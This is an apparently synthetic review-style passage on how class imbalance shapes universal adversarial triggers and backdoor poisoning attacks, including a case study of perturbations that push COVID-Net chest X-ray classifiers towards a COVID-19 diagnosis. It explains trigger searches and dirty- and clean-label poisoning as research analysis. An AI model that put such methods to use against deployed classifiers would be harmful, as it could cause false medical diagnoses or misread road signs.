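# How class imbalance affects universal adversarial triggers and targeted backdoors aimed at rare classes

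## Universal triggers, backdoors and uneven classes

Universal triggers and backdoors are two ways of making a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, give wrong answers on demand. In its basic form, each uses one fixed change, such as a faint pattern laid over an image or a few words put before a text, to shift the classifier's answer for almost any input, often to a class the attacker chooses. An attacker finds a universal trigger in an honestly trained model but has to tamper with the training to create a backdoor.

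Most work on backdoors assumes classes of equal size, but real data are seldom so balanced. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting tampered training data, mentions medical datasets where healthy samples might outnumber cancer cases by more than 1000 to 1. An attacker might target the common class to pass a sick patient off as healthy, or the rare class to raise a false cancer alarm. One would expect the rare class to be harder to target, since the model seldom predicts it. Testing this requires care, because the usual success figures change with class sizes even when the attack is equally effective.

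### Class scores

A neural-network classifier turns its input into a list of numbers called features. It computes a score, or logit, for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight learned in training, adding up the products and adding a constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe this standard arrangement in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, along with the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct class gets a high probability on the training examples.

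An attack has to overcome the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Class frequencies affect these scores, so the size of a class could matter to an attacker.

### One change for every input

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern can change an image classifier's prediction on most photographs. They looked for a pattern that stays below a size limit and changes the predicted class of at least a chosen share of all natural images when added to them. In one version, the limit is 10 units of brightness per pixel, where the brightest value in an average image is about 250. Their search goes through a set of sample images, enlarging the pattern slightly whenever it fails on one and shrinking it whenever it exceeds the limit.

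They used 10,000 sample images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The patterns changed the predictions for 78% to 94% of 50,000 images not used in the search, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A search over only 500 images still produced a pattern that fooled one network on more than 30% of new images, although at least half the classes had no image in the sample.

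That attack is untargeted, so any change in the model's answer counts as a success. In practice, most images end up in a few "dominant labels". A targeted universal perturbation has to satisfy f(x + v) = t for most images, where t is a class the attacker chooses in advance. The size limit stays the same. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, give 10/255 of the brightness range as a popular choice for both kinds.

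Attacks on text limit the trigger's length instead of the size of pixel changes, because words can't be altered by tiny amounts as pixels can. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put a short string of words, word pieces or characters in front of the input. They searched for the string that minimises the model's average loss for the target class across a dataset, which makes that class as probable as possible. On film reviews, adding three meaningless words cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%.

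"All inputs" usually means all inputs of one true class, here the positive reviews, and the choice of class affects how well the attack works. In the same paper, Wallace and colleagues also test the attack on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other (entailment), contradicts it, or neither. The best single-word triggers lowered accuracy by about 90 percentage points on entailment pairs but only by 8 to 19 points on contradictions. Rarity cannot explain this difference, because the three classes are almost equal in size. Wallace and colleagues connect it to biases in the wording of the dataset. Classes can therefore differ in vulnerability for reasons unrelated to their size, which matters when comparing one rare class with one common class.

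An attacker doesn't necessarily need real examples, either. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used the model itself to generate a batch of artificial texts for each class, then searched for triggers on those texts. Their trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same as a trigger made with real reviews. A shortage of examples in some class may therefore hinder a model's developers more than its attackers, at least when the attackers can look inside the model.

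### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea of a backdoor in a neural network. Its example is a road-sign classifier that works normally except when a stop sign has a particular sticker on it, which makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a buyer who tests the model on clean images doesn't notice the backdoor. The paper describes adversarial inputs, including universal perturbations, as bugs in non-malicious models, and distinguishes them from its own attack, which introduces the flaw. A backdoor attacker can also choose the trigger, while the maker of a universal perturbation has to find a pattern that the finished model is already vulnerable to.

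Attackers differ in how much they control. In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the whole model and hands it over. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes the same. Lin and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who can only put some tampered examples into the training data (poisoning). The victim then trains the model without knowing about the tampering.

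Poisoning can be dirty-label or clean-label. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with the target class, but a person who inspects the data will find mislabelled images, such as birds labelled as trucks. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Adding the trigger alone hardly works. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) found that even at a poisoning rate of 25%, only one class passed 50% success, because the model could classify the poisoned images by their ordinary features without learning the trigger. The paper's remedy was to distort these images slightly, which made them harder to recognise and the trigger easier to learn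 by comparison. Clean-label attacks still generally need more poisoned data and achieve lower success rates than dirty-label attacks, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

A clean-label attacker cannot poison more examples than the target class has, which limits attacks on rare classes. The clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) needed to poison 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set, which implies that the target class held a tenth of the data. If it had held a thousandth, poisoning all of it would have come to only 0.1% of the training set. Dirty-label poisoning has no such limit, and it changes the class sizes. Pang and colleagues point out that when the target is rare, poisoned examples come to dominate the class. The maker of a universal trigger cannot change the class sizes, which had already affected the model before the attack began.

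### Measuring and correcting imbalance

The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Experimenters usually create imbalance by removing part of a balanced dataset, which leaves either a long-tailed set or a step set. In a long-tailed set, class sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next. A step set has only two class sizes, large and small. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, make half the classes small by default. Lin and colleagues typically make nine out of ten small.

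The ratio alone says little about how much of the data a class holds. Take ten classes, 5,000 images in the largest and 50 in the smallest, so a ratio of 100 throughout:

| Shape | Images in total | Share of a largest class | Share of a smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, half the classes small | 25,250 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Long-tailed | about 12,400 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Step, nine of ten classes small | 5,450 | 92% | 0.9% |

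Almost all the training examples in the last of these belong to one class, while the first has five equally common classes. Two studies that both report a ratio of 100 may therefore have tested quite different class distributions.

Uncorrected class imbalance can greatly increase errors on the rare class. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a balanced set of film reviews and trained a model on the rest. The model misclassified 70.8% of negative reviews, compared with 2.9% of positive ones.

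Rebalanced training tries to undo this, and there are several ways to go about it:

- Resampling shows the model rare examples more often (oversampling) or drops common ones (undersampling). Oversampling repeats the same few examples, which the model may simply memorise; undersampling wastes data.
- Loss weights make a mistake on a rare class cost more. Under extreme imbalance the large weights can make training unstable.
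- Score adjustment adds to each class score, during training only, a multiple of the logarithm of the class size. With 5,000 and 50 images and a multiplier of one, the common class starts 4.6 points ahead, so the network has no need to learn that lead itself, and at test time the bonus disappears. Zhu and colleagues found that a multiplier other than one worked better on most of their datasets. A related method leaves training alone and corrects the scores afterwards.
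- Class-specific augmentation varies the training images (by rotating or flipping them, for example) with a strength set separately for each class.

On the film reviews, resampling brought the error on the rare class down to 45.9% and loss weights brought it down to 42.1%. The best method that Cao and colleagues tried uses a wider safety margin for rare classes and introduces the loss weights late in training. It cut the rare-class error to 30.8% but raised the common-class error from 2.9% to 4.9%. Rebalancing narrows the gap without closing it, so a "rebalanced" model in an attack study may still favour its common classes. Rebalancing can also interfere with an attack directly. Pang and colleagues note that strong augmentation can weaken a backdoor because it distorts triggers along with everything else in the image.

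### Fooling rate, success rate and baseline

The standard measure for untargeted attacks is the fooling rate, which has two definitions. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) follows Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in defining it as the share of images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) defines it as the share of images that do not receive their true label, which would include mistakes the model makes without the perturbation. However, the 2020 paper's figures do not fit its definition. One model misclassified 7.4% of clean test images, yet its reported fooling rate for a weak random perturbation is 0.4%, which makes sense only as a count of changed predictions.

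Under either definition, the class mix limits how high the result can be. Suppose a perturbation sends every image to one class. If the model already put 60% of the images there, only 40% of predictions can change, compared with 95% if it put 5% there. An untargeted perturbation that pushes towards a rare class therefore looks stronger than an equally forceful one that pushes towards a common class.

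The success rate of a targeted attack, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, errs in the opposite direction. It credits the attack with inputs that would have landed in the target class anyway. In the skin-lesion images of Hirano and colleagues about 10% of predictions were melanoma before any attack and about 65% were ordinary moles, so an attack aimed at moles starts from 65%. That starting value is the baseline. A simple correction asks how much of the remaining room the attack has used:

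corrected gain = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 test images and, with no trigger, assigns 600 to class A and 50 to class B. A trigger aimed at A has a success rate of 90%, and one aimed at B has a success rate of 80%. The trigger aimed at B moves 750 of the 950 images not already in B, a gain of 0.79, while the trigger aimed at A moves 300 of the 400 not already in A, a gain of 0.75. The rare class is therefore slightly easier to reach by this measure, but the raw success rates rank the common class first because they include images the model already assigned to the target class.

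The formula assumes that inputs already in the target class stay there, but a clumsy trigger may move some of them out. Tsipras and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only inputs whose true class is not the target. This removes most of the baseline, leaving only the model's tendency to mistake other classes for the target without a trigger.

The choice of baseline also matters. A random perturbation of the same size is a stricter comparison than no perturbation, because noise alone changes some predictions. Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because the added words have meanings of their own. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) put "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews, without any search, and accuracy fell from 91% to 38%. An optimised trigger lowered it to 9%. Much of the effect came from the ordinary meaning of the added words.

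The baseline also depends on the test set, which may be balanced even when the training set is not. Cao and colleagues, for example, removed images only from the training set and left the test set balanced. With ten equal test classes, a perfect model would give every class a baseline of 10%, however rare it was in training. A model biased towards common classes would give the rare ones a lower baseline.

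### Rare targets, rare sources and odd inputs

Attacking the rare part of a dataset can mean three different things. In the first case, the target class is rare, as when an attacker wants a model to read every road sign as "beware of reindeer", a sign it has hardly ever seen. In the second, the source class is rare and the target is common, as when the attacker wants the reindeer sign to read as a speed limit. The model's bias towards common classes may well help this attack. Lin and colleagues study the second case, so their results don't show whether rare targets are hard to reach. Rare sources are also easy to overlook in a pooled success rate, since they contribute few inputs on an uneven test set. In the third case, the attacker picks examples to poison at random, so few come from rare classes, and Pang and colleagues expect this to make those classes harder to flip.

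Classes of any size have outliers. A snow-covered stop sign photographed at dusk, for example, is an unusual input in a common class. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) presents a clean-label attack that poisons outliers, the examples in the target class that lie farthest from their neighbours in the model's feature space. The paper examines class size separately, using target classes of 150 to 1,500 images and comparing choosing outliers with choosing images at random in each.

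## Why a rare target class might be hard to reach

A rare class is expected to be a hard target mainly because uneven training data shift the class scores. Two other effects could matter: the model may learn too little about a class with few examples, and the trigger search may give too little weight to the less common source classes. These effects don't all work in the same direction, and a shortage of examples could even make a rare class easier to reach.

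### A head start for the common class

In a simple hypothetical case, a classifier assigns each input to class A or class B using a single number, x. The values of x are normally distributed in both classes, with a mean of −2 in class A, a mean of +2 in class B, and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The training set has 99 examples of A for every example of B.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input belongs to a class is proportional to how often the class produces that value of x, multiplied by how common the class is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

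score(class) = log P(x | class) + log P(class)

Ordinary training pushes a model towards estimating these probabilities correctly, so its scores come to include the last term. For the two bell curves, the difference works out as

score(B) − score(A) = 4x − ln 99 ≈ 4x − 4.6

With equal classes, the model would switch from A to B at x = 0. With 99 examples of A for every example of B, B's score starts 4.6 points lower, so the model switches at x = 1.15.

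Now let a trigger add a fixed amount to x, at most 2.5 in either direction, which moves the score difference by up to 10 points. A typical A input, at −2, is 8 points short of B in a balanced model, so the trigger carries it across. In the skewed model the same input is 12.6 points short and stays in A. Over the whole of both bell curves, the results are:

| Training | A taken for B, no trigger | A taken for B, with trigger | B taken for A, no trigger | B taken for A, with trigger |
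|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, 99 to 1 | 0.1% | 26% | 20% | 95% |
| Ideally rebalanced | 2% | 69% | 2% | 69% |

The skew protects B as a target, but it also makes B inputs very easy to push into A. Ideal rebalancing removes both effects.

Rebalancing here means the score adjustment described earlier, from *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020). The paper shows that if a model's scores reflect the true probabilities, subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score gives the lowest possible balanced error (the average of the per-class error rates). The adjusted model picks the class under which the input is most probable, regardless of how common each class is. In the paper's test on two overlapping classes, one with 5% of the data, training with the adjustment found nearly the best possible boundary.

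The size of the handicap depends on the source class as well as the target. With classes of 5,000, 500 and 50 examples, the handicap for reaching the smallest class is 4.6 points from the largest class but only 2.3 from the middle one. Between two classes of 50, there is no handicap. The handicap also matters less when the trigger is strong. If the trigger in the example could add 5 to x, it would succeed on 97% of A inputs in the skewed model and 99.9% in the balanced one. An experiment that allows large triggers could therefore miss a real handicap.

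### How well real networks fit the formula

Real networks follow the formula only roughly. Zhu and colleagues compared each class's share of the training images with the average probability that networks gave the class over those images. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the probabilities for rare classes fell short of their share by 20% on a ten-class dataset and by 72% on a hundred-class one, so the real handicap may be larger than the logarithm suggests. *Neural Prior Estimation* (2026) trained a small module to learn the class offsets from the network's features, without supplying the class counts. The offsets followed the same order as the class sizes, but with deviations that depended on how the features were arranged.

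The correction is imperfect too. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Menon and colleagues cut the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% by subtracting the log frequencies after training. Choosing the best multiplier for the correction cut the error to 19.1%. They say a multiplier is needed because a network's probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the network is right.

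Long training can undo some corrections for class imbalance. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied linear classifiers trained past the point where they classify all the training data correctly. They proved that loss weights and offsets added to the scores eventually stop having an effect, and the boundary settles halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. Of these corrections, only multiplying the scores by class-specific factors still shifts the boundary. The proof doesn't cover whole neural networks, but experiments on image datasets agreed with it.

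Corrections for imbalance can also go too far. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derive the same log offset and warn against combining it with balanced sampling, because the two together favour rare classes twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that, on a hundred-class dataset with a ratio of 100, adding balanced sampling to the log offset raised accuracy on rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4% and lowered it on common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%. In the invented classifier, correcting twice would put B 4.6 points ahead, and a trigger aimed at the rare class would then succeed 95% of the time.

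*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) comes closest to testing the handicap directly, although it altered each image separately rather than using a universal trigger. It trained classifiers on pairs of classes, such as photographs of men and of women, with 3,500 images of one class and between 875 and 3,500 of the other. It then attacked each classifier with images altered to fool other classifiers. When the men and women classes were most uneven, the strongest attack always worked on images from the rare class, whichever model it had used to alter them. Getting common-class images classified as the rare class was extremely hard. Rare-class images became harder to attack as the class sizes approached equality.

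A head start would produce this pattern, and an uneven test set can't explain it because the test images were evenly split. But the effect seems large for a ratio of four to one, which gives a head start of only 1.4 points. Attacks borrowed from another model may be so weak that they barely reach the boundary, in which case a small head start could decide whether they succeed. The model also had fewer images of the smaller class to learn from, which could have contributed.

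### Too few examples

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* that a long-tailed dataset has both uneven class proportions and a shortage of examples. Rebalancing can fix the proportions, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone* that it can't supply the missing information about rare classes. Altering the existing images doesn't reliably help either. When they applied the same kinds of augmentation to every class of a long-tailed dataset, between 21% and 38% of the classes lost accuracy, many of them rare.

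Results from Zhu and colleagues on scene photographs show the effect of this shortage. With the best log offset they tried, the network recognised 85% of the rare-class images it had trained on and 82% of the common-class ones. On new images, it recognised 25% for rare classes and 35% for common ones. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) gives a reason the offset isn't enough. The offset formula assumes that a class's training examples are distributed like its test examples, and a handful of images may not represent their class well.

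Having few training examples could make a class harder or easier to target, and it is hard to predict which. A network that has seen few variants of a class might recognise only inputs very similar to them. The class would then occupy a small region of the feature space, and a trigger that shifts many different inputs in the same way would seldom move them into it. But the network might also learn a shortcut. If all fifty photographs of a reindeer sign were taken in snow, it might learn to associate white patches with the sign, and a trigger could easily imitate those.

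Some training methods deliberately give rare classes larger margins. Cao and colleagues define a class's margin as the smallest amount by which the correct score exceeds the highest other score among that class's training examples. For a class with n examples and margin γ, their upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to 1/(γ√n), so a class with few examples needs a larger margin to get the same guarantee. With two classes, the best compromise makes each margin proportional to n^(−1/4). When the classes are imbalanced 99 to 1, the rare class should have a margin about 3.2 times as wide as the common one.

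Suppose the nearest examples of the two classes lie 4 units apart. A boundary halfway between them leaves 2 units on each side, but this rule leaves 3.04 on the rare side and 0.96 on the common side. A trigger then needs to move the nearest common-class input only 0.96 units to reach the rare class. Training that protects rare inputs from misclassification could make their class an easier target.

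In practice the effect may be smaller. According to *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023), these margins pack the examples of a class more tightly without truly enlarging the space a rare class takes up in the network's feature space. They also correct less of the imbalance than the log offset does. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Menon and colleagues report a balanced error of 26.7% with Cao and colleagues' margins and 22.3% with the log offset built into training.

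### The search for a trigger

The class mix matters on the attacker's side as well. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, treat the search for a universal perturbation v as the problem of maximising an average loss over N sample inputs:

maximise (1/N) · Σ loss(xᵢ + v), with v inside the size limit

A targeted search minimises the average loss for the target class instead. Both versions weight every input equally, so a source class with 90% of the inputs supplies 90% of the terms in the average.

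Suppose one class makes up 90% of the inputs and a second class makes up the rest. A trigger that succeeds on 95% of the first class and 20% of the second has an overall success rate of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, but the average of its two per-class rates is only 57.5%. Another trigger succeeds on 80% of each class, so it scores 80% by either measure. An attacker who goes by the overall rate would choose the first trigger, even though it fails on four out of five inputs from the smaller class. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) found that real perturbations do work unevenly across source classes.

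However, the search minimizes a loss rather than counting successes, and a small class can have a disproportionately large effect on that loss. The loss for one input is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target class. If 90 inputs have a target probability of 95%, their losses add up to 4.6. If the other 10 have a target probability of 1%, theirs add up to 46. A targeted search can therefore still reduce the loss a lot by moving those 10 inputs toward the target class, provided some trigger can do so without losing the other 90.

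Untargeted searches maximise a loss that has no upper limit, so a perturbation can score well by making the model extremely confident in a few wrong answers while leaving other inputs correctly classified. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency". Both that paper and Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss for each image to prevent it.

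Averaging explains why a trigger might fail on rare sources, but not why a rare target would be hard to reach. In an untargeted attack, it may even favour a rare class. To change most predictions, the perturbation has to move inputs out of the common class, and with two classes they can only go to the rare one. The head start has the opposite effect, so where the inputs end up shows which effect is stronger.

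### Where the imbalance enters

Class sizes can be uneven in the victim's training data, the optimisation set, the poisoned examples and the test set. The victim's training data create the head start and the shortage of examples. The optimisation set, meaning the inputs on which an attacker searches for a trigger, determines how much each source class counts in that search. It need not resemble the training data, since *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) made targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images. An attacker could therefore use a balanced optimisation set against a strongly biased model, or the reverse.

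Backdoor attacks, unlike universal adversarial triggers, poison the training data, and this largely cancels the common class's head start. Suppose a training set has 9,900 examples of A and 100 of B, and an attacker adds a trigger to 100 of the A examples and relabels them as B. The ratio of A to B falls from 99 to 49, which reduces A's head start from 4.6 points to 3.9. More importantly, every training example with the trigger is now labelled B, so once a model has learned to recognise the trigger, B's rarity in the rest of the data no longer counts against it. The harder question is whether 100 examples are enough for the model to learn the trigger.

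The class balance of the test set affects the reported figures but not the model or the trigger. Reporting success separately for each pair of source and target classes keeps the larger source classes from dominating those figures.

For universal triggers, an experimenter can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. If only one of them were at work, these would be the results:

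| Change | Head start | Shortage of examples | Averaging over sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideally rebalance the victim's training | Rare targets become as easy to reach as common ones | A difference remains | No effect |
| Collect ten times as many training examples of every class | No effect | The difference shrinks | No effect |
| Balance the optimisation set | No effect | No effect | Success on rare sources rises |

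Deleting examples to create imbalance changes both the ratio and the number of examples, so experimenters who do this need one of the first two changes to tell the head start from the shortage. The shortage is the hardest of the three to test because it could make a rare target either harder or easier to reach, so both low and high success rates against a rare class would be consistent with it.

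## Chest X-rays: a rare COVID-19 class

In early 2020, public collections of chest X-rays held thousands of images of healthy lungs and ordinary pneumonia but very few of COVID-19. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) combined several of these collections to train *COVID-Net*, an open-source network that sorts X-rays into three classes: normal, pneumonia from other causes, and COVID-19. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked its Small and Large versions with universal perturbations. COVID-19 made up about 1% of the training images, yet it was generally the easiest class to make the networks wrongly predict.

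### The models and the search

Hirano and colleagues downloaded the models and the data on 1 May 2020, when the class sizes were as follows:

| Class | Training images | Share | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,966 | 58.7% | 100 | 43.3% |
| Pneumonia | 5,451 | 40.2% | 100 | 43.3% |
| COVID-19 | 152 | 1.1% | 31 | 13.4% |

The imbalance ratio of 52 reflects how new the disease was. According to the project's *COVID-Net* web page, its dataset had grown to over 30,000 images by November 2021, of which 16,490 showed COVID-19.

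Wang and colleagues rebalanced each training batch, the small group of images that a network learns from in one step. Without any correction, models trained on the 2020 images would have started with the normal class about 4 points ahead of COVID-19 by the log-frequency rule. In a later version of the project's code, the file *data.py* replaces some images in every batch with COVID-19 ones and can also multiply the loss for each class by a weight. Hirano and colleagues report that the models they attacked gave extra weight to COVID-19. The correction seems to have worked on clean images, since Small recognised 27 of the 31 COVID-19 test images and Large recognised 30.

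Hirano and colleagues made each perturbation with much the same search as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They went through the 13,569 training images in random order, up to 15 times, altering the perturbation whenever it failed on an image and keeping the change only if it worked on that image. In the targeted version, a change worked only if the model then classified the image as the chosen class.

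They measured size by the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, and by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. For each norm, they set the limit at 1% or 2% of the average for X-rays in the dataset. Under the maximum norm, this lets each pixel change by up to about 2.4 or 4.7 brightness levels out of 255, whereas work on photographs often uses a limit of 10. As baselines, they also tried random patterns of the same size.

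### Aiming at each class

The table gives the success rate on the test images in per cent, with the random pattern's rate in brackets. The corrected gain follows, which is the attack's improvement over the random pattern as a share of the largest improvement possible.

| Model, norm, size | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Euclidean, 1% | 78.4 (46.3), 0.60 | 71.4 (41.6), 0.51 | 74.0 (12.1), 0.70 |
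| Small, maximum, 1% | 64.9 (45.9), 0.35 | 61.9 (41.6), 0.35 | 84.0 (12.6), 0.82 |
| Large, Euclidean, 1% | 71.4 (44.2), 0.49 | 66.2 (39.0), 0.45 | 95.2 (16.9), 0.94 |
| Large, maximum, 1% | 56.7 (44.2), 0.22 | 53.2 (40.3), 0.22 | 92.2 (15.6), 0.91 |
| Small, Euclidean, 2% | 97.8 (39.0), 0.96 | 98.7 (35.9), 0.98 | 99.1 (25.1), 0.99 |
| Small, maximum, 2% | 96.1 (39.4), 0.94 | 98.3 (37.7), 0.97 | 100 (22.9), 1.00 |
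| Large, Euclidean, 2% | 98.3 (34.6), 0.97 | 98.7 (32.9), 0.98 | 100 (32.5), 1.00 |
| Large, maximum, 2% | 93.9 (35.9), 0.90 | 98.3 (33.8), 0.97 | 100 (30.3), 1.00 |

With 2% perturbations, the attack succeeds so often against every class that success rates differ little between classes. Hirano and colleagues note that attacks on networks for ordinary photographs need perturbations of 5% or more to succeed over 80% of the time. They suggest that chest X-rays look so alike that many may lie close to the boundary between classes.

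The 1% perturbations are more informative. The corrected gain ranges from 0.70 to 0.94 for COVID-19 and from 0.22 to 0.60 for the two common classes. In the first row, the raw success rate is higher for normal than for COVID-19, but removing the baseline reverses the order. The one exception is the training images in that setting, where the gain is 0.70 for normal and 0.67 for COVID-19.

The small number of COVID-19 test images matters little, because an attack aimed at COVID-19 has to get the 200 images from the other classes classified as COVID-19. For the Large model under the maximum norm, the gap between COVID-19 and the other targets is at least 35 percentage points, while the sampling error on each figure is only two or three points. But each figure seems to come from a single perturbation, since every percentage matches a whole number of the 231 test images, so another run might give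 somewhat different results.

COVID-19 images were also hard to move out of their class. When Hirano and colleagues used 1% perturbations to target the normal or pneumonia class, Small still classified almost all the COVID-19 images correctly, although it misclassified about half the pneumonia images as normal and about half the normal images as pneumonia. At 2%, it misclassified almost all the COVID-19 images as well. This evidence is weaker because each of the 31 COVID-19 images accounts for 3 percentage points.

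A model biased towards its common classes would show the opposite pattern, with rare images easy to move out of their class and other images hard to move into it. The COVID-19 images may have resisted partly because of how the search worked. A perturbation aimed at the normal class could fail on all 152 of them and still succeed on 98.9% of the training set, so they had little influence on the search. That doesn't explain why other images moved into the COVID-19 class so easily.

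### Where untargeted perturbations send the images

Even when Hirano and colleagues chose no target class, their perturbation caused most images to be classified as COVID-19. At a size of 1% under the maximum norm, it moved more than 70% of the normal and pneumonia test images into that class for the Small model and about 90% for the Large model. At 2%, it moved almost all of them.

By simple arithmetic, sending every image to a rare class changes more predictions than sending every image to a common one. If the model classifies every clean image correctly and everything ends up in class c, then

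fooling rate = 1 − share of class c

On the training set, this gives 98.9% for COVID-19, 59.8% for pneumonia and 41.3% for normal. The search has no rule favouring COVID-19, but it alters the pattern again for each image whose prediction has not changed. There are 7,966 such images when the pattern pushes everything towards normal, and only 152 when it pushes everything towards COVID-19.

These figures are upper limits only for perturbations that push all images toward the same class. A perturbation that caused normal images to be classified as pneumonia and pneumonia images as normal could exceed them, but it would have to push the two classes in opposite directions.

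The measured fooling rates at 2% are close to the ceiling for COVID-19, and they are the same under both norms:

| Image set | Ceiling for COVID-19 | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 98.9% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Test | 86.6% | 87.4% | 85.7% |

Small's fooling rate slightly exceeds the test ceiling because the rate counts changed predictions, and the model's clean predictions don't match the true classes exactly. The accuracy figures on the project's web page imply that Small assigned 28 clean test images to COVID-19 and Large assigned 33. Classifying every image as COVID-19 would therefore change 203 of 231 predictions in Small, or 87.9%, and 198 in Large, or 85.7%. The measured rates correspond to 202 and 198 changes, so the perturbation against Large reached this maximum.

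Hirano and colleagues say the fooling rates are higher on the training images because they made the perturbations from those images. At 2%, the class mix accounts for almost all of the difference. COVID-19 makes up 13.4% of the test set but only 1.1% of the training set, so an equally complete attack has a fooling rate about 12 percentage points lower on the test set.

### Arithmetic or loss weights

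Hirano and colleagues offer two explanations for the dominance of COVID-19. One is the arithmetic above. The other is that the loss weights may have made the model's decision about COVID-19 more sensitive to small pixel changes. Under either explanation, an untargeted perturbation would push images towards COVID-19, so we can't use the untargeted results to distinguish between them.

The targeted results suggest that the arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. In a targeted search, a changed prediction counts only if the new prediction is the chosen class. The search had to change the predictions for 99% of the training images when the target was COVID-19, compared with 41% when it was normal, yet at the 1% setting it still usually did better with COVID-19.

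The random patterns provide stronger evidence. On clean test images, Large predicted normal 108 times, pneumonia 90 times and COVID-19 33 times. With a random pattern at 2% under the maximum norm, those counts became 83, 78 and 70. Small's COVID-19 predictions rose from 28 to 53. Nobody optimised these patterns to change predictions, so the models themselves must tend to predict COVID-19 when something disturbs the image.

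The cause of this lean is less clear. The loss weights could be responsible, especially together with the extra COVID-19 images in each batch, because two corrections for the same imbalance can overshoot. For example, if COVID-19 images made up a third of each batch and each counted three times as much as any other image, they would carry 60% of the total weight. The rarest class in the data would then effectively be the most common one in training.

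The origin of the images could also be responsible. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, which is slightly later than the one in the attack study, all the normal images come from one collection and the COVID-19 images from four others. If these collections differ in graininess or compression, the network might learn to associate a fine texture with COVID-19, and faint noise could then imitate that texture. Wang and colleagues found that the network relied mainly on the lungs in the several COVID-19 images they examined. That makes it less likely that the network used text or markings at the edge of the picture, but a texture could cover the lungs too.

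Attacking a model trained without loss weights could separate the two explanations. So could searching for the perturbation on equal numbers of images from each class, which would give every destination class the same ceiling of 66.7%. Hirano and colleagues did neither, and both their models were trained on the same data. The result could also be a coincidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found dominant labels even when they used equal numbers of images per class. With three classes, a dominant label unrelated to class size would be the rarest class a third of the time.

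Pandey and Merill ran a similar test in a small undated study, *Securing AI-Driven Medical Diagnostics*, but COVID-19 was the largest class. It had 111 training images, while normal lungs and pneumonia had 70 each. They made a universal perturbation using one network and tried it on two others. One of these, EfficientNetB0, classified every normal and pneumonia test image as COVID-19. The arithmetic would have favoured the other two classes, because 72% of images were outside each of them and could be moved into it, compared with 56% for COVID-19.

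This might mean that something about COVID-19 X-rays, or how they were collected, leads models to classify perturbed images as COVID-19 regardless of class size. But the test set had only 40 images from the other two classes. Pandey and Merill also describe the attacker's goal as a COVID-19 diagnosis but the perturbation as one that causes any misclassification, so it is unclear whether they chose COVID-19 as the target.

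### Retraining on universal perturbations

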